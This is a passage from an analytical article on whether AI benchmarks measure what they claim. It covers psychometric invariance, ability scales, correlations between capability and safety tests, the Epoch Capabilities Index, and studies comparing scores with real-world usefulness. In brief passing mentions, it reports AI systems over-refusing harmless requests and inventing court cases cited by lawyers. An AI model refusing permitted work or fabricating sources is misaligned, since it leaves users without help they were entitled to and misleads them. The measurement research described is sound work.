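Here $X_i$ is a person's answer to question $i$ and $\xi$ is the trait, for example extraversion. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the trait affects the answer, $\alpha_i$ is a starting level, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects the answer. Psychologists estimate these numbers from human answers, and the same numbers may not hold for a language model.

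To compare two groups, they need measurement invariance:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

$F$ is the distribution of answers and $g$ is the group. The equation means that people with the same amount of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. A mathematics problem about cricket scores may fail this condition. Of two pupils who are equally good at mathematics, the one who knows the rules of cricket is more likely to get the problem right, so comparing them on it would be unfair.

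A personality questionnaire shows how easily one can miss such a failure. The Big Five questionnaire asks people to rate statements about themselves from 1 to 5. Some statements are reversed, so that agreeing with "I tend to be quiet" counts against extraversion, and a rating of $c$ scores $6 - c$. Now take a program that gives the same rating to everything. If half the statements for a trait are reversed, its average is

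$$\frac{c + (6 - c)}{2} = 3$$

whatever the rating. In one human sample, the averages for the five traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66. A program that prints "agree a little" 60 times would therefore come out with a thoroughly ordinary human personality. In earlier work, Sühr and three of the same co-authors found this habit of repeating one answer in real chatbots. A researcher who only checks whether a model's averages look human has run a test that the model could hardly fail.

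Sühr and colleagues then compare the loadings for people and GPT-4. In a sample of 470 people, open-mindedness has a loading of 0.60 on the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", so it explains about 36 percent of the variation in their answers (the square of 0.60). For GPT-4, which answered the questionnaire 100 times, the loading is 0.25, or about 6 percent of the variation. Either the statement doesn't measure open-mindedness in GPT-4, or GPT-4 has no such trait, and in both cases the score can't be interpreted as it would be for a person.

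The experiment is weaker than the argument. The human figure comes from differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 figure comes from random differences between 100 runs of one model. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, open-mindedness might not explain much of the variation either. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to each of 18 statements, so the researchers had to leave those out. They accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, and report that giving the model different personas didn't produce invariance either. Testing many models would make the comparison fairer, but nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be, since thousands of them are derived from a few.

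"Error" is also a strong word for what they have shown, because they acknowledge that nobody can prove that language models lack personality. They argue that the human interpretation has no support yet, which puts the burden of proof on whoever asserts it.

The same worry applies to tests written for models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so raising a model's law score by 10 points adds about 176 correct answers, as many as raising its chemistry score by 58 points. A simple average over all questions therefore gives law more weight than chemistry, though few people think law is a better sign of general intelligence. Sühr and colleagues object to calling the result of such a test a measurement of intelligence, but not to using it to rank models.

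### Reading an exam score as an exam score

One reply is to drop the claim about traits. The University of Sydney article says that benchmarks measure task performance, not intelligence, and on that reading a score on Humanity's Last Exam shows only how many of its questions a model can answer. Counting how many chemistry questions a model and a student each get right does not require showing that they understand chemistry in the same way. Better test construction, with a sound answer key, a fair sample of questions and a margin of error, would then be nearly enough to support this narrower claim.

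Reading scores purely as task performance gives up more than it seems to, because people care about exam results for what they suggest about everything the exam leaves out. Someone who passes the bar exam almost certainly knows that lawyers mustn't invent court cases, so the examiners needn't ask. That isn't a safe assumption about a language model that passes. Sühr and colleagues mention a judge in Wyoming who sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up. Anyone who reads scores only as task performance has to test separately for each thing that examiners take for granted in people.

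### Scales built from the demands of tasks

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, want to keep the concept of ability without calibrating abilities on a population of people or models. Their project, ADeLe, starts by rating what each task demands on 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5+". Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover other features that make a task harder, such as its length. A written rubric defines each level with examples. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. The puzzle may need level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

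The researchers checked a language model's ratings against people's, then had it apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions. They gave the questions to 15 models and worked out each model's ability on every scale from how its success rate changed as the demand rose. In a simplified case with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is below the demand.

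This approach also lets evaluators check what a benchmark measures. The ADeLe Team compared claims about which abilities 14 benchmarks test with the demands of the benchmarks' questions. The team used a strict standard, counting a benchmark as measuring an ability only if it had enough questions across the levels of that ability's scale. SciBench had the highest overlap between claims and findings, at 40 percent. Nine benchmarks had no overlap, including those based on the SAT and the LSAT, two American admission tests.

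The scales predict results reasonably well. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, both from kinds of task the predictor hasn't seen, the predictor gives the first a higher chance of success 73 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the model. Random guessing would do so 50 percent of the time. Some of that accuracy has little to do with mental abilities, because the predictor also uses how unusual a question is, how long it is, and how easy its answer is to guess.

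ADeLe answers part of Sühr and colleagues' objection. Its scales don't shift when the set of models changes, and it leaves out human concepts that make little sense for software, such as processing speed. But its list of abilities still comes largely from human psychology, and its levels reflect what people find demanding. The 15 models are also old, and the ADeLe Team is asking for help with a version that suits newer models and agents.

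The team makes a larger concession when it compares its scales with a rival set from the OECD. It found that the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as someone then fits a predictive model to real results. This is convenient for predicting where a language model will fail. But if different lists of abilities predict about equally well, good predictions can't show that "logical reasoning", or any other listed ability, exists in the language model and causes its answers. Sühr and colleagues, who use Borsboom's definition of validity, want evidence that the ability exists and has this effect.

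## Do tests with different names measure different things?

Companies report separate scores for reasoning, knowledge and coding, and for safety qualities such as freedom from bias. Separate names make sense only if the tests measure separate things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the example of two mathematics tests, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that does well on one should do well on the other. But if MATH scores correlate as strongly with scores on a geography quiz as with scores on FrontierMath, the correlations give no evidence that MATH measures anything specifically mathematical.

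Hardt defends rankings by pointing out that different benchmarks put models in similar orders. But this agreement also makes it harder to claim that tests of "reasoning" and "knowledge" measure different things.

### Concepts and methods in one table

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure several concepts, each by several methods, and correlate every test with every other. Suppose evaluators test reasoning and refusal (whether a model turns down harmful requests), each once with multiple-choice questions and once with written answers that a model grader scores. The table shows two sets of results they might get. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

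| Pair of tests (correlations invented) | What they share | If the names are right | If the format decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by multiple choice, reasoning in writing | Concept | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Refusal by multiple choice, refusal in writing | Concept | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Reasoning by multiple choice, refusal by multiple choice | Format | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Reasoning in writing, refusal in writing | Format | 0.30 | 0.65 |
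| Reasoning by multiple choice, refusal in writing | Neither | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Reasoning in writing, refusal by multiple choice | Neither | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The results in the third column show both convergent and discriminant validity, because tests of the same concept agree most closely even when their formats differ. In the last column, the names are a poor guide to what the tests measure. An evaluator who had only the two multiple-choice tests would find a correlation of 0.70 between reasoning and refusal, and might try to explain why models that reason well refuse more often.

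Benchmarks don't fit this design neatly. Nobody has built a set that covers every concept in every format. Psychologists also usually compare a new test with an already validated one, and hardly any benchmarks have been validated.

### What 53 models did on 56 benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing whole groups of benchmarks. Hanna Wallach co-wrote the study, which applies two of the seven checks in Wallach and colleagues' framework. The researchers noted what the creators of each benchmark said it measured and gave similar concepts a shared label. This gave four labels for the 17 capability tests (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven for the 39 safety tests (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour). They then ran 53 models, from very small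 ones to some of the largest open ones, on up to 1,000 questions from each test.

They dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. Four no longer separated the best models from the middling ones, and the other four seemed to reward models for following the answer format. One of the second four, bAbI, has instructions to reply with a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of its 1,000 questions is a two-step route, such as "west north". On those questions, 47 models scored zero. The check used to pick out the second four is rather weak, because it only compared the order of three models with their order in HELM, the Stanford suite, and three models can easily swap places by chance.

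For the remaining 48 benchmarks, the researchers compared how each pair ranked the models. For 37 of them, they also compared answers to single questions, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The simplest version gives each model $m$ an ability $\theta_m$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$:

$$P(m \text{ answers } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

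A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 percent.

For every pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and used two methods to predict which of them were right. One method used a single ability for each model across both tests, and the other used a separate ability for each test. If the tests measure different things, separate abilities should predict the hidden answers better. The team scored each method by how often it gave a right answer a higher chance of being right than a wrong one.

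| Pair of tests | Gain from using separate abilities, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.2 |
| Two reasoning tests | 1.6 |
| One knowledge test and one reasoning test | 1.1 |
| Two refusal tests | 2.1 |
| Two over-refusal tests | 1.0 |
| One refusal test and one over-refusal test | 6.2 |

A model's reasoning ability predicts its answers on a knowledge test about as well as it would if knowledge and reasoning were one ability. Model rankings support the same conclusion. Apart from summarization tests, which did rank models differently, capability tests with different labels agreed as closely as those with the same label, and the average difference in agreement rounded to 0.00.

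Safety tests had the opposite problem, as tests of refusal, safety detection or bias often disagreed with other tests of the same name. Some correlations were close to zero or negative. The average correlation between two tests with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were slightly more closely related to capability tests than to safety tests with other labels. A link to capability makes sense for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, because a more capable model can answer more of the questions correctly. WMDP scores also depend on how cautious a model is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the test's 1,000 questions, and the scoring counted each refusal as a wrong answer.

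An over-refusal test checks whether a model wrongly turns down harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. Models that did better on refusal tests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests, with an average correlation of −0.42. But a negative correlation doesn't show that two tests measure different things. A thermometer marked in degrees of cold would have a correlation of −1 with an ordinary one, and both would measure temperature. Part of what the refusal and over-refusal tests measure is probably one tendency to refuse, scored in opposite directions. The single-ability prediction can't account for this because it assumes that more ability helps on both tests, so the gain of 6.2 points exaggerates the difference between them. Still, the correlation is far enough from −1 that a model could refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

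### Format, and a bias test that tracks reasoning

Desai and colleagues examined whether tests agree because they share a concept or a scoring format. For the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they fitted a regression that predicts the correlation between two tests from whether they share a concept and whether they share a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between model graders and all other scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

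These figures probably overstate the influence of format. In this comparison, every test with a model grader is a refusal test, and all but one of the refusal tests use a model grader, so format and concept are nearly the same variable. The reasoning and comprehension tests mostly share a format, but they would agree anyway because capability tests generally do. The one refusal test without a model grader, a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, does support the finding, since it ranks models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests. Model graders have their own biases, but replacing the default grader with another on four benchmarks left the results almost unchanged.

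The bias tests are better evidence. Several of them give separate scores for gender and race. On average, the correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same group from different benchmarks. No correlation can exceed 1, so the average correlation between different benchmarks' scores for the same group was at most 0.28. A model that is unfair to women may well be unfair to ethnic minorities too, which would explain some agreement within a benchmark, but not why two tests of gender bias agree so little.

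BBQ matters most in practice. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just have poor reading comprehension. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning tests was 0.15 stronger than its correlation with other bias tests, with a 95 percent interval from 0.07 to 0.23. This is a fairly low bar because bias tests agree so little with each other, and it doesn't prove that BBQ measures only reasoning. But BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark from the study that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer could improve that score by making the model better at reading, without changing how it treats people.

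DecodingTrust-Fair has a similar problem. In this test, a model predicts from a person's race, gender, age and education whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The test counts a model as fair if it predicts high incomes equally often for each group. A model with more knowledge of existing inequality may show larger gaps and so score worse, and the test's results correlate more strongly with those of knowledge tests than with those of bias tests. The same check left OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, with its original label, so the check doesn't relabel every test.

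Most of these results don't depend on old models. When Desai and colleagues split the models at October 2024, eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The difference in agreement between capability and safety tests grew from 0.21 among the older models to 0.38 among the newer ones.

### When the parts of a concept needn't agree

Safety tests can be well made and still have low agreement with each other. Desai and colleagues point to the Apgar score, which doctors give newborns by adding up points for five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. The signs don't have to rise and fall together, because the score is meant to summarize a baby's condition, not to detect one hidden cause. Dropping muscle tone because it correlates weakly with heart rate would make the score worse.

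Harmlessness may be a concept of this kind. In the invented example of demeaning text, System B rarely compared people to animals but often called disabled people "inspirational". If one test covered only the first pattern and another only the second, their results would disagree, and both tests could be sound. We can't tell from correlations whether the tests cover different patterns or one of them is faulty, so somebody has to read the definitions and the questions. Either way, a company can't treat a good result on one bias test as evidence of how its model would do on another.

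Capability tests agree too closely to support the claim that they measure different things. Desai and colleagues say that their comparisons don't account for a single general dimension that may affect nearly every benchmark. Other researchers have based a measuring instrument on that dimension.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks in its collection and found a median of 0.73. For pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, the median was 0.79, and for pairs from different categories it was 0.68. These correlations are high, but if scores follow a bell curve, two tests with a rank correlation of 0.73 still put about 23 percent of pairs of models in opposite orders. Some of the correlations are based on as few as five models.

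Where Desai and colleagues see names that the data don't support, Epoch AI sees a reason to combine the scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. It applies the idea of item response theory to whole benchmarks:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The slope $\alpha_b$ is larger when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then changes the score a lot.

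The formula lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose that both slopes are 1 and that model X scores 73 percent on an easy benchmark and 27 percent on a hard one. X must be one unit above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are two units apart. Model Y has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50 percent, which puts it level with that benchmark and one unit above X. We can also predict that Y would score about 88 percent on the easy benchmark. Real scores never fit together this neatly, so software looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

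True item response theory uses answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used average scores instead, because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question. As a result, splitting a benchmark in half and entering both halves would roughly double its influence.

The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scaled every other model's score to those two. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

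One number predicts a model's separate scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula explained 81 percent of the variation on average. It made larger errors on some tests. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues state that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do.

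Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a pattern in what the single number leaves out. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then the next best sum, and so on. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave positive weight to the benchmarks. The second, which was borderline significant, gave positive weight to tests in which models carry out tasks on a computer and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague immediately recognized this pattern as Claude's, and the five models that scored highest on the second component were all Claude models.

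Epoch AI and Desai et al. largely agree that capability tests with different names mostly rank models alike. They disagree about whether to treat this as a failure of the labels or as a discovery about the models, and the answer depends on why the scores are correlated.

### Why scores might rise together

Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words because they are older. Among children who are all exactly ten, this relationship mostly disappears. Size and release date could similarly make language models' scores on different tests rise together, since bigger and newer models tend to do better at everything.

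Kearns checked this by removing the effect of size. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) removed the effect of release date instead. They used different measures of how closely scores move together, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

| Study | Models and tests | Effect removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 open models, 19 tests | Size | Average correlation of 0.64 | 0.48 |
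| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | Release date | First component has 90% of the variation | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 versions of models, 12 tests | Release date | First factor has 74.5% of the shared variation | 59.6% |

Size and date explain a good part of the pattern, though far from all of it. Newer models are better because of better data and training methods, so removing the effect of date also removes real progress. Zhu makes this point and treats the adjustment as a way to find out what the benchmarks measure beyond what a model's date already predicts.

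The part that remains does not have to be a single ability either. Krakauer lists other possible causes: models learn from much the same internet text, and developers work towards the same well-known benchmarks. On open leaderboards, many models are modified copies of a few originals. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 such models and linked about 40 percent of the variation in scores to model size. They linked about 9 percent to who had contributed the model, which was more than they could link to its architecture.

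A common factor can appear even when no common ability exists, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued about human intelligence in 1916. Suppose there are 100 unrelated small skills, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis would show a strong general factor in these scores, even though the skills are unrelated.

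Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability improves a model at everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they all do so because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both. Epoch AI takes Anthropic's Claude models as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and this didn't make the models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be an unusual task that no developer has trained for, but outsiders can't identify one because they don't know what is in the training data.

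If scores on different tests rise together because they depend on a shared ability, a jump in mathematics scores is a reason to expect better legal advice. If they rise together because developers happen to invest in many skills at once, the jump is only a sign that the developer spent money on mathematics.

### How many abilities

Researchers who look for separate abilities use factor analysis, which estimates how many hidden quantities, or factors, are needed to explain the correlations between tests. Different studies have found one, two, three and eight factors. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, but they had only 29 models, and Kearns notes that the fit fell well short of the usual standard in social science. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried but failed to sort the results of 591 models into the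 abilities that psychologists recognize in people. Instead, they found one general factor that explained 66 percent of the variation, and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialized knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

Some of this conflict comes from the rules for deciding how many factors to keep. A strict rule keeps only factors larger than those found in random numbers, while looser rules keep more. Zhu therefore also tested whether extra factors help to predict scores left out of the analysis. Zhu was interested in four benchmarks that imitate paid work or the use of software tools. Under the strict rule, these formed no factor of their own. Yet three factors predicted a model's score on a hidden benchmark better than one did, by about 4 percent of the total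 variation. The improvement also appeared for the other eight benchmarks, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. A single index seems to lose some information, but the lost information isn't specifically about economic work.

Kearns proposes a way to keep size and ability apart. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" adds to ordinary factor analysis the assumption that each ability depends partly on the model's size:

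$$\text{ability}_{k} = w_k \log(\text{size}) + \text{a remainder}$$

The new model also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, which is flat near the bottom and top of the scale, whereas ordinary factor analysis assumes a straight line. Kearns applied it to 19 groups of tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, ranging from detecting sarcasm to naming a shape from the code that draws it. Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor with 72 percent of the shared variation. The new model split it into three, with 41, 36 and 14 percent.

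Kearns interprets the dominant factor as mostly a stand-in for size. However, a version that used the S-shaped curve but no information about size produced nearly the same split (41, 37 and 14 percent). The curve therefore seems to be the main cause of the split, and the three new factors were still clearly related to size.

In a second experiment, Kearns hid one group of tasks at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and predicted how the best-scoring fifth of models would do on the hidden group. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a rival method based on principal components and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone. Kearns's method did better than its closest rival on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70 percent of the improvement came from one group. The data are also old. The leaderboard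 stopped taking models in March 2025, partly because its tests didn't cover the reasoning and agent skills of newer models. Separating size from ability is a good idea, but this evidence doesn't yet show that doing so recovers real abilities.

### What one number can support

An index can be useful even if its components have no single common cause. A consumer price index combines the prices of bread, rent and petrol, which change for different reasons, and it lets people compare this year with last year even after shops have stopped selling some of the goods. The Epoch Capabilities Index similarly lets people compare language models over time, even though individual benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for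 models without that kind of training. Few benchmarks could support that comparison alone, because most are either too easy for today's models or too hard for those of 2023.

The index also explained 85 percent of the variation in METR's time horizons, compared with 62 percent for the typical single benchmark. Time horizons measure the length of the tasks that a model can complete, and they weren't used to build the index. This is encouraging, but the index and the time horizons have both risen steadily over time, and any two measures that do so will be highly correlated.

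A combined score depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues say that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may score low despite being excellent in its own field, and that developers can train for the benchmarks. There is some evidence that developers of open models do this more than others, which would make their models look closer to the leading ones than they are.

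A high index score doesn't support a claim about a named ability. If tests of reasoning and knowledge rank models in the same order, a company whose model leads on a reasoning test has shown only that the model is generally strong. To show that it is strong in reasoning in particular, the company would need a test on which models that reason well but know little outscore models that know a lot but reason poorly. The results of Desai and colleagues suggest that few current benchmarks meet this requirement. Epoch AI does publish separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These can show buyers that a model does unusually well on one group of tests, and they don't require a theory of what mathematical ability is.

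Safety is less suited to a single number. Suppose we average a refusal score and an over-refusal score, where 100 is perfect on each. A model that refuses every request gets 100 and 0, one that never refuses gets 0 and 100, and one that refuses at random half the time gets about 50 on both. All three average about 50, but the first is useless, the second helps with any request, however harmful, and the third refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often. A regulator who saw only the average couldn't tell which of them a company was about to release.

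## Do scores predict how well models serve people?

A benchmark has what Wallach and colleagues call predictive validity if its scores predict how well models do in practice. If models with higher scores reliably got more patients to book their repeat blood tests, for example, a hospital wouldn't need to care whether the benchmark measures reasoning or general ability. Researchers rarely check for predictive validity because, besides running the test, they have to find out what happened to a patient, a piece of code or a client's project. The studies that check mostly concern medicine, software and office work. Most find that scores overstate what people get from a model, but by much more for some kinds of work than for others.

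### Patients and exam questions

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), by Andrew Bean and others at Oxford, reports a trial in which 1,298 people used chatbots to assess medical scenarios. The participants did far worse than the models did alone. A model tested alone is given the whole case, but a person using one has to describe the problem and interpret the reply, and users often leave out important facts.

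A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these steps can cost. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice in 90 percent of cases when it has all the facts and in 30 percent when an important one is missing. If 60 percent of users mention everything important, and 70 percent of those who get the right advice follow it, the share of users whom the chatbot leads to the right decision is

$$(0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3) \times 0.7 \approx 0.46$$

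A model that gets 99 percent of complete cases right would raise this figure only to 50 percent. If the old model instead asked enough questions to get the facts from everyone, the figure would be 63 percent. A developer who looked only at the score on complete cases would probably try to raise that score, even though better questioning would help more.

People who assess a scenario also aren't ill themselves. Someone with real chest pain may describe it better than someone reading about it, or worse because they are frightened. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information.

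*MentalHospital* (2026) tests whether models can draw out the facts in simulated psychiatric encounters, comparing 12 models with 8 clinicians and 14 medical trainees. On objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than Baichuan-M2, the best specialised medical model, and the experienced clinicians scored 37 points higher. The clinicians also did better than the best model at professional interviewing, which includes gathering information efficiently (4.25 against 3.72). But the best models scored higher than the clinicians for expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22) and appropriate treatment (3.48 against 2.96). Whether clinicians or the best models come out ahead therefore depends on which part of the consultation a hospital scores, at least with simulated patients.

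Many medical benchmarks reuse questions from licensing exams. Alaa and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, checked popular ones against real clinical data and found significant gaps in their construct validity. They describe the experiments as a proof of concept, so the work is better evidence that such checks are possible than of how large the gaps are across medicine. A gap could arise because exam questions put the relevant facts in one paragraph. A diabetic patient's record, by contrast, may run to years of notes, most of them about something else, and the decisive result may be missing because nobody ordered the test. Medical schools can leave the skill of handling such records out of the written exam because students also spend years working with patients under supervision.

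### Code that passes and code that people accept

In 2025 the nonprofit evaluator METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they took 19 percent longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent, so a survey of users would have missed the slowdown.

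The result surprised METR because the best models of the time could complete 40 to 52 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. But a fix that passes the benchmark's automatic tests gets into a real project only if the maintainers, the people responsible for the code, accept it. To find out how much this matters, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of its 500 tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

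Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions. To account for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68 percent of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a rate of 34 percent became 50 percent. After this correction, approval rates were still on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests.

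The true gap could be somewhat smaller, because the maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes from their projects' history, which would set the human standard too high and make the models look worse. It could also be somewhat larger, because METR told the maintainers not to mind if a fix lacked new tests, which a real reviewer might well insist on.

Some of the rejected fixes failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, and the benchmark can't distinguish models by these faults. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each produced 60 to 63 fixes that passed the tests, yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality.

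METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would revise the fix after the maintainer's comments, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. But a score of 60 percent doesn't mean that a model would resolve 60 percent of a project's problems unaided. Progress on the benchmark may also overstate progress in usefulness, though the evidence for this is weaker. Approval rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark scores, but when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, which could easily be due to chance.

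METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up trial in which more recent models did speed developers up. Some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work, so METR couldn't reliably estimate the size of the speedup. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer withholds the first five to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, the trial will find no effect. Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time one task takes from start to finish a poor measure of how much they get done in a day.

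### Work that a client or employer would take

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience created the tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts then compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, they rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2.

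These figures count ties in the model's favour. If a model and a professional were equally good and one comparison in ten was a tie, the model would get 55 percent, so 47.6 percent is a little further from equality than it looks. Like Arena's votes, these comparisons also don't show whether either piece of work was good enough to use.

People disagree about which work such a test should cover. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so unevenly spread. Their rival benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design and quantitative trading. That makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but an estate agent deciding whether to buy a subscription will learn little from it. BusinessGhana's *Are AI agents ready for the workplace*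 contrasts GDPval with APEX-Agents, which tests sustained tasks in a few highly paid professions and is harder for models.

Models score much lower on tests that require a finished job. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as game development, product design and data analysis. A panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). They accepted the best agent's work on 2.5 percent of projects. By mid-2026 the best figure was still below 5 percent, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. On another test, of 91 knowledge-work tasks, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved 3 percent, according to The Decoder.

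| Test | Date | What counts as success | Best model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | September 2025 | An expert rates the work as good as a professional's, or better | 47.6% of comparisons |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | A reasonable client would accept the project | 2.5% of projects |
| Test of 91 knowledge-work tasks | 2026 | The model fully solves the task | 3% of tasks |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | November 2026 | The work meets the standard for an employee | No task, with an average score of 82% |

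The tasks differ, but the definition of success probably explains a good part of the spread. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and a model meets each of them 85 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will meet 17 requirements on average, but it will meet all 20 on only about 4 percent of projects ($0.85^{20} \approx 0.04$). At 95 percent per requirement, it would complete 36 percent of projects, and at 99 percent, 82 percent. A modest rise in the average score can therefore greatly increase the share of projects that clients would accept, and models can be improving even during a long period when hardly any projects succeed.

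### Two models with one index score

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research, and experiment design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

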